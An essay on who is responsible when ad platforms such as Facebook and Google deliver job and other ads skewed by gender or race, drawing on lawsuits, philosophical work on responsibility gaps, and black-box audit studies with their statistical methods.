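In a US lawsuit over discriminatory ads, Facebook argued that the companies buying ads were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when those ads appeared. *Discrimination through optimization* quotes this argument and calls it misleading. The researchers bought ads with the same budget and eligible audience, and Facebook delivered them to very different people, so the advertiser's targeting and budget could not have determined who saw them. The paper describes delivery as "conducted and controlled by the advertising platform itself".

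Automatic bidding gave Meta more control over who sees an ad, because an advertiser that leaves the bids to Meta can't bid more to reach women when its ad is reaching too few of them. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* that correcting the bids is then the platform's responsibility, not each advertiser's.

A defender of Meta could answer that the bids only carry out the advertiser's wish for clicks, but the platform also has its own aims. Baumann and colleagues explain that users who see dull or upsetting ads may stop browsing, which leaves the platform with fewer slots to sell. So it subsidizes ads that it predicts will interest the user. The platform introduced this subsidy because it earns more when ads match users, and the garage or hospital that placed a job ad did not ask for it.

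Critics also object to the platform's profit. Naomi Hirst, who led Global Witness's campaign on digital threats, said after the UK test that Facebook, "in pursuit of clicks", appeared to be "replicating the biases we see in the world". The objection rests on the principle that whoever earns from an activity should pay for the harm it does. This is a good reason to make the platform pay for prevention, but profit alone is a weak reason to find it at fault. The employer also gains from cheap clicks, and a newspaper earns money from its ads without being at fault for everything that follows from them.

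The critics have a stronger argument about what the platform knows. An advertiser sees a summary of its own ad's audience, and a user sees only the ads they are shown. *Discrimination through optimization* gives the example of a user whom Facebook has inferred to be "not interested in working at a lumber yard". Facebook lets users remove some of the interests it has assigned to them, but gives them no control over negative inferences like this one. The user would miss the job ad without learning that it existed, and the employer would not learn that the user had missed it, so only Facebook could connect the inference to the missing ad.

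Meta did lack data on race at first. According to its white paper, platforms commonly collect gender and age when people open an account, but without labels for race the company found it hard to assess whether its products reproduced bias. It later adopted a method that uses surnames and locations to estimate the racial makeup of a group, with safeguards against inferring the race of any one person. Meta therefore had a real excuse for a time for not knowing about racial bias, though it was able to fill that gap itself, and it had no such excuse for gender.

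In April 2019, Global Witness looked at figures in Facebook's public ad library for an ad about jobs at Facebook itself. Only 3% of the people who had seen it were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of Facebook's UK users were. The figures don't show whether Facebook had targeted younger people or its delivery system had shown the ad mostly to them. As both the employer and the platform, Facebook could have found out which.

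Employers used to advertise for mechanics in magazines aimed at men. In SLPI's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising*, Hirst says online advertising is different because a woman who wanted such a job "could just as easily go to a shop and buy that magazine", but has no equivalent online. *Discrimination through optimization* adds that an employer could once be sure of reaching a broad readership by buying space in a newspaper, and that any journalist could see which ads the paper carried.

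Hirst's answer goes a little too far, because Meta's ad library lets anyone search for active job ads, including ads aimed at other people. This helps a woman already looking for garage work but does little for one who would have considered the job only after seeing the ad, and employers advertise partly to reach people like her.

The charge in these arguments is that Meta was careless. It ran a process that could foreseeably steer jobs away from women, had the means to check for this, and did not correct it. None of the arguments requires that anyone at Meta wanted women to miss the ad. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took the same view in its 2025 decision, saying that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, monitoring is needed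 because the software learns from clicks and can reinforce a stereotype if nobody monitors it.

Global Witness has asked governments to make companies assess the risk that their algorithms discriminate, reduce that risk until it is negligible, and publish the assessment. An independent regulator with the power to run its own audits would oversee the work.

A platform's carelessness is harder to excuse after it has been warned about a problem. Real Women in Trucking brought a legal charge over how Facebook delivers job ads. According to the law firm Gupta Wessler, Facebook had already acknowledged the problem and agreed to study it, but had not committed to act. One example in the charge is a truck driver ad whose audience was 6% female, although women made up 54% of users interested in job hunting. This is the complainants' account, but if it is accurate, Facebook knew enough to look for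 the problem and perhaps enough to start fixing it.

A duty to monitor also requires some idea of what counts as a bad result, and the auditors do not consider every uneven audience bad. They think a mostly female audience for cosmetics ads might reinforce stereotypes but is unlikely to matter legally, whereas the same skew in job or housing ads might be unlawful. Two of them worked at Upturn, which, in its summary of *Discrimination through optimization*, urges policymakers and platforms to consider delivery and "not just the targeting choices of advertisers". Upturn has also argued in a legal brief that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for content others post on them, should not fully shield Facebook's ad business.

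### The case that the system reflects other people's conduct

Meta's white paper describes the winner of each auction as the ad that "delivers the most total value for both people and the advertisers". Each slot holds only one ad, so if Meta shows a mechanic's job to someone with no interest in it, that person misses another ad, perhaps for a job they would have liked better. Meta therefore asks how evenly a platform should have to spread information about a line of work in which one group is "substantially less interested".

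It also compares advertising with hiring. People who check hiring for discrimination consider applicants' qualifications, and people who check lending consider applicants' finances. Yet Meta's Variance Reduction System compares an ad's viewers with everyone who was eligible to see it, whatever their interests. By analogy, it would be fairer to compare the viewers of an ad for a mechanic's job with people who might want to be mechanics. The trucking charge partly does this by comparing the ad's viewers with job hunters, but many job hunters don't want to drive a truck.

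Baumann and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what a platform loses by ignoring such differences. The simulated platform showed a job ad whenever the expected payment for a click was higher than the value of showing something else, and its predictions were perfectly accurate. In one scenario, men had on average a 4.8% chance of clicking and women 0.5%. Requiring the platform to show the ad to equal shares of men and women cost it 4% of its earnings from the auctions in which the ad competed.

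Advertisers can lose as well. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click on a job ad. If 10,000 men see it, the employer gets 200 clicks. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women see it, the employer gets 150, a quarter fewer from the same number of views.

But the simulation also weakens Meta's argument. The researchers tried a different rule, under which the ad had to reach the same share of interested women as of interested men, counting as interested anyone who would click on the ad if they saw it. That rule cost the platform only about 0.01%. So an employer can accept an audience with fewer women because fewer women want to repair cars, and still insist that the women who do want to hear about the job as often as the men. Unequal interest doesn't justify passing over those women. The researchers invented the click rates, and real predictions are less accurate, so the actual costs may be quite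 different.

Meta also has to guess at people's interests. In its white paper, Meta asks whether the answers would change if people stated their preferences explicitly. The answers probably should change. A woman has no complaint if Facebook stops showing her ads for garage work after she has said she doesn't want it, but she does have a complaint if a model ruled her out because of her clicks on other things, especially as she can neither see the inference nor correct it.

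In its white paper, Meta concedes that even genuine preferences may have an unjust history. It gives the example of the US housing market, where past injustice has shaped what people want and do, and accepts that personalized ads can perpetuate these effects. Miranda Bogen, the white paper's first listed author, had earlier worked on *Discrimination through optimization* at Upturn, and the two documents differ less on the facts than Facebook's courtroom argument would suggest. Meta's remaining defense is that an advertising company did not create these inequalities and may not be the right body to repair them. That position is reasonable if the platform only passes the inequalities on, but a platform that adds to them is responsible for the harm it adds.

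Meta can also attribute skewed audiences to competition between advertisers. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* explains that employers and colleges compete for ad slots with companies that place a higher value on reaching certain groups. Those companies can outbid a job ad for women's attention without any ill will toward women. *Discrimination through optimization* reports that when one ad was run at several budgets, men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. A small employer might therefore reach mostly men because it had little to spend.

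Competing advertisers influence the price of showing a job ad to each user, but the platform designed the auction that lets those prices determine who sees it. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) describes an auction that limits how uneven an ad's audience can be, and reports that it worked with only "a minor loss to the revenue of the platform". A platform that keeps the ordinary auction for job ads has therefore made a choice, even if it never considered the alternative.

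Advertisers contribute through the ad itself. The auditors found that changing an ad's picture could change its audience, so an employer that illustrates a vacancy with a photograph of a man may help attract men. But they also found that Facebook's software probably classified the picture automatically and skewed delivery from the start, before users had reacted to the ad. This skew can't be a response to how women treated that ad, although it may reflect how people had treated earlier ones.

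Meta can also point to its ban on discriminatory targeting. "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender," its spokesperson Ashley Settle said of housing, job and credit ads in 2023. In 2021 the ban still covered only the United States and Canada, and Facebook approved UK job ads that Global Witness had deliberately set to exclude women or people over 55. Facebook had asked the group to confirm that it complied with the non-discrimination policy, but apparently did not check. The group withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. By the time of the Dutch decision, according to Dotto, Meta's restrictions also applied in more than 40 European countries and territories.

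The ban stops an employer that wants to exclude women, but it does not affect the mechanic's ad, for which nobody had selected a gender. It could make delivery more important, as *Discrimination through optimization* points out, because advertisers with fewer ways to narrow an audience leave more of the selection to the platform. In the Dutch case, Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of its algorithm, so its software may have been using gender to choose who saw job ads while Meta prohibited employers from doing so.

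Finally, Meta warns that if one platform restricts its advertising, advertisers will move to another without such safeguards. They might, and women would then be no better off. But this risk is a reason to apply the same rule to every platform, and Meta itself asks how the industry could "level the playing field".

### A mechanic's job ad

Suppose a garage places an ad like the one Global Witness used in 2021. It aims the ad at all UK adults and asks the platform for clicks, and 96% of the people who see the ad are men.

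| Party | What it chose | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The auction rule, the data behind the predictions, the menu of objectives and, with automatic bidding, each bid | The sex ratio of the audience while the ad was running, and how the predictions and bids produced it | The predictions, the bids or the auction rule for job ads |
| Garage | The wording, the picture, the budget, the objective and the eligible audience | The sex ratio, once Facebook's report showed it, but not the reasons for it | The picture, the budget or the objective, and where else to advertise |
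| Rival advertisers | Their own audiences and budgets | Nothing about this ad | Only their own campaigns |
| Users | Which pages to follow and which ads to click | Nothing about an ad that Facebook did not show them | Their own activity and some settings, but not Facebook's negative inferences |

Users and rival advertisers helped cause the result, since different clicks or bids would have produced a different audience. But they knew nothing about this ad and had no practical way to influence who saw it, so it would be strange to hold them responsible. Meta has a better argument than blaming them, which is that nobody did anything wrong because its system accurately predicted who was most likely to want the job and showed them the ad.

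The 96% figure can't refute that argument, because Global Witness counted the people who saw the ad and did not measure how many women would have clicked on it. If 24 men wanted such a job for every woman who did, a 96% male audience would match the interest exactly.

Facebook could test this by showing the ad to a random sample of UK adults and comparing how often men and women clicked. An employer can't run that test through the ordinary auction, because the auction selects who sees the ad. Meta is therefore best placed to collect the evidence that would best support its defense. In the Dutch case, the institute found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. In the table, the platform is the party most able to find and correct the skew. Whether the platform was wrong not to correct the skew depends partly on the results of such a test.

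### The employer that sees the figures and carries on

The garage did nothing wrong when it placed the ad. It asked for all adults and had no particular reason to expect that Facebook would deliver the ad almost entirely to men. But after a day or two, it opened Facebook's report and saw that 96% of the viewers were male. From then on, it knew it was paying for skewed delivery. The garage could see the skew, and *Discrimination through optimization* warns that skewed delivery might create liability even for advertisers that can't see it.

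The advertiser can respond in several ways, though none is certain to work. It could try another picture, raise the budget or ask Facebook to optimize for views instead of clicks. Running a second ad for women only would be more direct, but Meta now prohibits that for job ads in many countries. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that some US federal contractors must take steps to diversify their recruitment, yet advertisers have lost many of the tools for reaching underrepresented groups on purpose.

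The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke could target its Google ads by gender because help for small businesses is not a restricted category. To correct the skew in its ads, it split its budget between campaigns, using gender targeting in some of the advertising while still reaching users whose gender Google had not labeled. This reduced the skew but cost more than ignoring gender. The advertisers most likely to face a discrimination claim, such as employers and landlords, can't use this method in the United States.

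An employer such as the garage can also recruit outside the platform, by contacting training colleges or posting the vacancy on a job board. Meta similarly argues in its own defense that people hear about jobs through many channels, so the audience of one ad may not reflect who had a chance to apply. A garage that makes up for its Facebook ad in this way bears little blame.

A national repair chain that fills its vacancies mainly through Facebook is in a different position. If it reads similar reports every month and carries on because the clicks are cheap, it has decided that saving money matters more than whether women hear about its jobs. Its share of the responsibility grows with each report and with the resources it had to act differently. That does not reduce Meta's share, because Meta has the same figures and can change parts of the system that employers cannot.

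### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree about what causes the skew. Corpus and Koenecke name three main causes, which can operate together: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond to ads. If few women would click on the mechanic's ad, Meta is right that its system partly reflects what users want. But if the software relied on a stereotype and underestimated women's interest, Meta produced that part of the skew.

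Meta designed the Variance Reduction System to reduce uneven ad delivery whatever its cause, because the causes are hard to separate. That is reasonable for a remedy, but if Meta can't tell the causes apart, it has little basis for insisting that the innocent ones explain the result.

They also disagree about whether a platform can correct the skew without losing too much revenue or too many clicks. The size of the loss is a factual question, but whether 4% is too much is a value judgment. So is the choice between reaching equal shares of all men and women and reaching equal shares of those who are interested.

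Even if the two sides settled all of this, they could still disagree about whether unintended harm is enough for liability. The critics think that a failure of care is enough. A defender of Meta can reply that a company has not discriminated if it never meant to exclude women and only followed the best predictions it had. The Dutch rights body and, as Reuters reported, the French one both found indirect discrimination, which does not require intent. It occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A platform may still try to justify the practice under that standard, and Meta would most naturally point to the ads' relevance to users.

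## The argument that no one is fully responsible

Critics blame Meta for the mechanic's ad, and Meta points to its users and advertisers. A third possibility is that nobody deserves the blame. Some philosophers argue that machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which the victims of a harm seem to deserve an answer but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. These philosophers did not have advertising in mind, and their argument fits some advertising cases much better than others.

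### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame require that the person had control over what happened and knew the facts that mattered. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has no control over the crash, and a nurse who injects a drug that was mislabeled at the factory does not know what it is. Most people would excuse both, but not if the driver had skipped the car's inspections or the nurse had ignored a warning.

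In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias applied these conditions to machines that learn. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave. If it behaves that way and someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible, because the manual gave the operator control. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argued that this division fails when a machine changes its own rules while it runs.

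One of his examples is an office tower with elevators that learn from the building's traffic. An elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevators will eventually keep waiting times to a minimum. But it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, because the elevators had changed their settings since leaving the factory. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. In outline, the argument is:

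1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine keeps changing its behavior in use, in response to its surroundings.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, and often cannot inspect what it has learned or step in quickly enough.
4. So some of the harm it does is outside any person's control and knowledge.
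5. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
6. So nobody deserves blame for that harm.

Matthias does not argue for the fifth step, but most later writers accept it. He also thought society could not give up these machines, since no fixed program could explore Mars or manage the elevators in a busy tower. This claim is less convincing for advertising. Newspapers sold job ads for generations without predicting who would respond, and Facebook stayed in business after it withdrew nearly all of its self-reported targeting terms in 2017.

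### The older problem of many hands

The difficulty of finding someone to blame is older than machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organization. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the result and whether they acted willingly and knowingly.

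Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without being liable for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

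All four appear in the advertising cases. Google said that its keyword filters, and later its YouTube search tool, had not worked as intended. Facebook argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where their ads appeared, though it owned the system that placed them. It blamed users for "Jew hater" and an algorithm for "white genocide conspiracy theory". Both explanations may have been true, but each time Facebook blamed someone or something other than its own staff.

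"Jew hater" is mainly a case of many hands, since it took both users' words and engineers' decisions to make it a targeting option. This did not require machine learning, because a fixed rule can turn every profile entry into an option. The result was also a list of words, and Matthias exempted software that stores information as explicit symbols because people can inspect and correct it. Later interest categories depended more on software's inferences about users, but they also had names that an employee could read.

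Delivery skew is closer to the elevator case. Meta's models learn from new clicks, and an engineer who inspected one would find numbers rather than a list of who will see an ad for a mechanic's job. Nobody at Meta could have predicted whether a particular woman would see that ad on a particular evening.

But the executive in the tower suffered from one bad wait, whereas the complaint about the mechanic's ad concerns a ratio. In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical knowledge doesn't settle the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of elevators run close to their best, any of them may still fail. That is fair to the elevator company, but it doesn't help Meta, because a 96% male audience is itself a statistic, and Meta could have measured such figures across thousands of job ads. The argument therefore works better for a single missed ad than for the skew that critics object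 to. Many people also contribute to the skew, through users' clicks and rival advertisers' bids.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) criticize this debate for treating responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and a gap can occur in any of them.

Culpability, the kind of responsibility Matthias wrote about, is blameworthiness for wrongdoing and depends on intention, knowledge or control. The two authors point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability before learning machines existed, and that opaque software makes these gaps worse.

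Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its conclusion. A Meta engineer would have the same trouble if a woman asked why she never saw a job ad for mechanics. Secrecy can also leave people without an explanation, as with Google's YouTube blocklist.

Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. Meta and Google are private companies, but some of their customers are public bodies. The US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google might have to explain to citizens why its ads had reached too few women. Much of the reason was an auction that Google ran and the agency could not inspect.

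Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and to promote goals that society shares. Some people do not realize they have this duty, and others know it but lack the skill or the will to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the developers of Facebook and Twitter who appear in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* as a striking example of the first group. Sandberg's 2017 statement suggests something similar about Facebook's targeting menu, since nobody there had expected such misuse. After the company promised that people would review new options, it could no longer say that it had not seen the duty.

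One kind of responsibility can be missing while another is present. In September 2017 it was debatable whether anyone at Facebook was culpable, but the company soon explained where the terms had come from. The case of the mechanic's ad in 2021 was closer to the reverse. Researchers had published evidence of skewed ad delivery two years earlier, so Facebook could hardly claim ignorance, but it probably could not have told any particular woman why she had not seen the ad.

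### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that automated systems leave no gap in responsibility. John Danaher summarizes the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) as two cases. If the harm traces back to people, they can answer for it. If it does not, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, as it would be after an earthquake. Neither case leaves a gap. This may be right, but we would still have to work out which case the mechanic's ad belongs to.

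Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but she is still to blame because she took no care. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs thinks that those who believe in gaps have not explained when that happens.

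Matthias's own examples tend to support him. The programmer of a system for diagnosing lung cancer escapes blame because he has done everything possible to avoid missing a tumor, even though this causes more false alarms. Matthias also concedes in a note that an elevator company might be responsible for selling elevators without properly warning of their dangers. Facebook took no comparable care with the millions of profile terms that nobody had read.

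Sandberg described the 2017 failure as an oversight, and a few philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for an oversight. Unlike a reckless person, who knows about the risk and goes ahead, a negligent person has not thought of it, so there may be no bad state of mind to condemn. Königs replies that this excuse, if it works, does not depend on the machine's autonomy. It would equally excuse a landlord who never thought to have the gas boiler checked. Few tenants would accept that excuse, and Facebook's is no better, given what the company already knew about its users.

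In Königs's example, unlike at Facebook, a single engineer designed, built and operated the vehicle. Königs stipulates this to set aside the problem of many hands. In a large company, the carelessness may be that checking was nobody's job, and then the managers who assign the jobs are the natural people to ask why nobody checked. Some philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, think that a group can be responsible in its own right, in which case Facebook could deserve blame even if each of its employees had an excuse.

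Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, would do little damage. Engineers can still be blamed for carelessness, which answers the worry that a gap would lead them to stop taking care. Champagne replied in 2025, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, that this position is unstable because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it should trouble people. That objection is partly about words. A more practical difficulty is that blaming careless engineers requires outsiders to tell carelessness from bad luck, and in advertising the platform holds most of the evidence.

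*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The advertising cases give some reason to want this distinction, because not knowing who at Facebook approved a feature is a different problem from the right people having no control over it. Disclosure would solve only the first problem.

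### Control over a risk

Matthias infers a lack of responsibility from a lack of control over a particular event. Himmelreich (2019) rejects that inference in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. In his example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Although the commander did not choose those targets, the commander controlled whether anyone in the area faced the risk of a wrongful attack.

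By Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. The outcome can be general, such as people being exposed to a risk.

Facebook made a comparable choice when it turned profile text into targeting options without review. That choice made it almost certain that some hateful term would appear on the menu, and none would have appeared otherwise. Facebook therefore controlled whether its menu would contain hateful categories, though not how users would word them. The same reasoning applies to ranking job ads by predicted clicks. If Facebook had instead shown the mechanic's ad to randomly chosen UK adults, about half the viewers would have been women.

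Himmelreich's argument covers only control, but blame also requires knowledge. He also limits the argument to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. Facebook had that choice too, as it showed when it later shortened its list of terms.

Others make a similar point about the decision to use an unpredictable system. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behavior. They are less sure about the developers, who have less power over such decisions. Ezio Di Nucci, whose argument Danaher discusses, goes further and holds that people who hand a decision to a machine keep all the responsibility they would have had for making it themselves. Danaher finds this too strong, because a decision to delegate can be reasonable even when the result is bad.

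Whether a company acted reasonably depends on how much care its system called for. Simpson and Müller compare learning machines to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts this if the risk is fairly shared and as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that learning machines lack the settled standards that bridges have, and that engineers should not be the only ones to set them. They note that courts in medical cases have grown less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as malpractice. Targeting menus also lack a settled standard. Without an accepted failure rate, nobody can say whether Facebook's 2018 clean-up of its menu was good enough.

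### Welcome gaps and convenient ones

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever patient gets it, and may feel guilty for years. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But this would spare people the burden only if nobody then tried to find a human to blame.

He restricts the argument to tragic choices, in which serious moral claims conflict and none outweighs the others. He also requires a reliable system that takes those claims into account, and open discussion before anyone delegates the decision to it. The "Jew hater" segment did not involve a tragic choice, because Facebook gave up nothing of moral importance by removing it. Delivery skew is a harder case, since an even audience also has drawbacks. But the ordinary auction does not weigh fairness against those drawbacks, so Meta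 cannot claim to have delegated that judgment to it.

A company might also obscure its own responsibility by giving a task to a technology. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), and Facebook's ad categories are one of their cases. They argue that Facebook saved the cost of having people approve categories while implying to advertisers that its automated suggestions were relevant. According to Danaher, they also accuse Facebook of denying responsibility for what had already happened. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's statement "that is on us". It is more plausible when applied to Facebook's argument in court that advertisers were wholly responsible.

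People can also blame the wrong person. Danaher cites a warning from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who compares the human user of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", people blame the user, who had little say in the design, and spare the company that built and controls the technology. In advertising, the person nearest to the harm might be a junior employee who placed the garage's ad, or a Facebook reviewer who approved "white genocide conspiracy theory". The reviewer deserves some criticism, but managers decided how many terms reviewers had to check and how much time they had, and the public knows nothing about either.

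### The first discovery and the fifth recurrence

When a harmful category is discovered, people can easily confuse the questions of who deserves blame for it, who should compensate the people it harmed, and who must prevent the next one. The answers can differ, and they change over time.

In September 2017 there was a real but moderate case for blaming Facebook. The company had not seen "Jew hater" among its ad-targeting categories, but it knew enough to expect something similar. The failure was carelessness spread across many employees, most of whom had done nothing they could have recognized as wrong.

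Compensation is a separate problem because it is hard to identify whom to pay. Königs calls a person morally liable when they have a moral duty to pay for damage they caused, and he leaves open whether such a duty can be just without blame. The critics' argument from profit would support payment, but there was no identified victim to pay, since nobody has shown that an antisemite used the category. With delivery skew, there are too many possible victims. If 5,000 women miss an ad for a single vacancy, at most one of them would have gotten the job, and nobody can tell which. For harm that nobody anticipated, Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which compensate people without making any individual liable.

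Facebook had a duty to prevent another case as soon as ProPublica contacted the company, because only Facebook could change the menu. This duty did not depend on whether anyone was to blame or had been harmed. An employee who joined the following week and took over the review would have had the duty without any share of the blame.

Later cases on Facebook involved treason, the white genocide theory, Nazi leaders and pseudoscience. The fifth was "militia", which turned up in March 2021 after Facebook had said it was gone from targeting. The company could no longer claim ignorance, and it could not claim lack of control either, because it could have searched its own records for a word it had banned. The case for blaming it was therefore much stronger than in 2017, even though the harm may have been smaller. There is no evidence that any advertiser reached people through the label after its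 removal, so again nobody had an obvious claim to compensation.

This time, Facebook could not immediately explain why the label had survived, which left a gap in moral accountability just when the gap in culpability had mostly closed. A fine would not necessarily help. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that rich companies can simply pay, and that liability rules seldom cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm.

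They propose instead that every such system should have at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its limits and knows that they may have to answer for it. At Facebook, that person could have been in charge of checking that banned terms stayed off the menu. If the company had given someone that job after 2017, that person could be asked about "militia". If it had not, the managers involved were responsible for leaving the job unfilled.

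## What causes delivery skew: the audit evidence

If a banned term such as "militia" remains on a platform's targeting menu, the source is clear without an experiment. It is harder to tell why a job ad reaches mostly men, because the same audience can result from the advertiser's own targeting, the platform's predictions, competition from other advertisers, real differences in interest, or a shortage of women online while the ad runs.

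The advertiser's report looks the same whatever caused the skew, so researchers have designed experiments that rule out some of the causes. In these black-box audits, they work from outside the system, as ordinary users or paying advertisers, and infer how it behaves from the results.

### Two early studies of Google

A search for "Latanya Sweeney" on the Reuters website once brought up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record under that name. Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, wanted to know whether such ads appeared more often for some names than for others. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she searched for 2,184 full names on Google's site and on the Reuters site, which carried ads supplied by Google. Parents had given each first name mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies.

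On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 81% to 86% of Instant Checkmate's ads for people called DeShawn, Darnell or Jermaine, but in only 23% to 29% of those for Geoffrey, Jill or Emma. Overall, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. Dustin, a mostly white name with a rate of 81%, was one exception. The wording did not depend on whether the person had a record. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral ads, although Instant Checkmate's database had arrest records under all three names.

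These ads varied with the name searched rather than the person searching, so this was not delivery skew in the usual sense, but it raised the same question about cause. When an advertiser gave Google several versions of an ad, Google showed them equally often at first and then favored whichever got the most clicks. Even if Instant Checkmate had supplied the same versions for every name, a racial pattern would have developed if people clicked on "Arrested?" more often after searching for a Black-sounding name. The company told Sweeney that it had assigned its ad text by last name, not first name. If that was true, clicks are the more likely cause, but Sweeney could not check this and left the question open.

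In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used 1,000 automated browsers instead of real users. They set half to male and half to female on Google's ad settings page, then sent them all to the same 100 employment websites. The browsers then collected the ads Google showed them on the *Times of India* website. Ads for a coaching service promising executive jobs paying "$200k+" appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

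The browsers behaved alike and never clicked on an ad, so the gender setting must have caused the difference, though the researchers could not tell who had used the setting. Google allowed advertisers to target by gender, so the coaching service may have chosen to target men. Google's software may also have learned from real users that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service for ads shown to women.

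The result was also hard to reproduce. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to the male group, but the overall difference between the two groups' ads was no longer statistically significant. Of five experiments on gender, only the original gave a significant result. The researchers thought it more likely that Google had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system", and did not accuse the company of breaking its own policies.

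These two studies are more than ten years old, and the Google ad system they describe has since changed. They showed that ads could differ by race or sex in ways nobody had announced, but neither could separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's.

### The price of reaching women

A researcher who places an ad knows how it was targeted. For a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in many countries. They targeted men and women alike, but more men than women saw the ad.

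Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the result to price. Advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so a system that tries to get the most from a fixed budget buys more views from men. A lack of interest among women did not explain the skew. *Discrimination through optimization* notes that Facebook had more female users than male ones, and that the women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than the men did. Corpus and Koenecke cite the study as evidence that competition alone can skew an ad intended to be neutral.

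If price matters, an advertiser that spends more should reach more women. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this on Facebook for *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran one ad at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 and changed nothing else. The audience went from mostly male at the lowest budgets to mostly female at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US adults, and −0.73 when it targeted people whose phone numbers the researchers had generated at random. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling line.)

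Price therefore affects who sees an ad, but it shifted the audience by only about ten percentage points. It also can't explain why some ads reach an audience of nearly all women. If women cost more to reach, price should lower the share of women in every ad's audience, so something else must be causing that skew.

### Comparing two ads

To look for that cause, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed the paired-ad audit, in which researchers run two ads at the same time, with the same budget, settings and eligible audience, and compare who sees each. Outside conditions, such as fewer women being online that day or a cosmetics company bidding heavily for women, affect both ads. The researchers therefore look only at the difference between the two audiences, not at whether either is evenly split. They have found no skew if both audiences are 60% male, but if one is 60% male and the other 40%,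 something about the ads themselves has caused the difference.

The auditors then ask whether the difference could be due to chance. They let s₁ and s₂ stand for the share of a group in each audience, n₁ and n₂ for the number of viewers, and p for the group's share of both audiences combined, and they calculate:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A larger Z makes chance a less plausible explanation for the difference. Most audits require a Z of at least 1.64 if the researchers predicted the direction of the difference, or 1.96 if they didn't. Suppose Black users make up 52% of one ad's viewers and 44% of the other's. With 1,500 viewers each, Z is about 4.4, which is strong evidence of a real difference. With 200 viewers each, the same gap gives a Z of only 1.6, and the researchers would report finding no skew.

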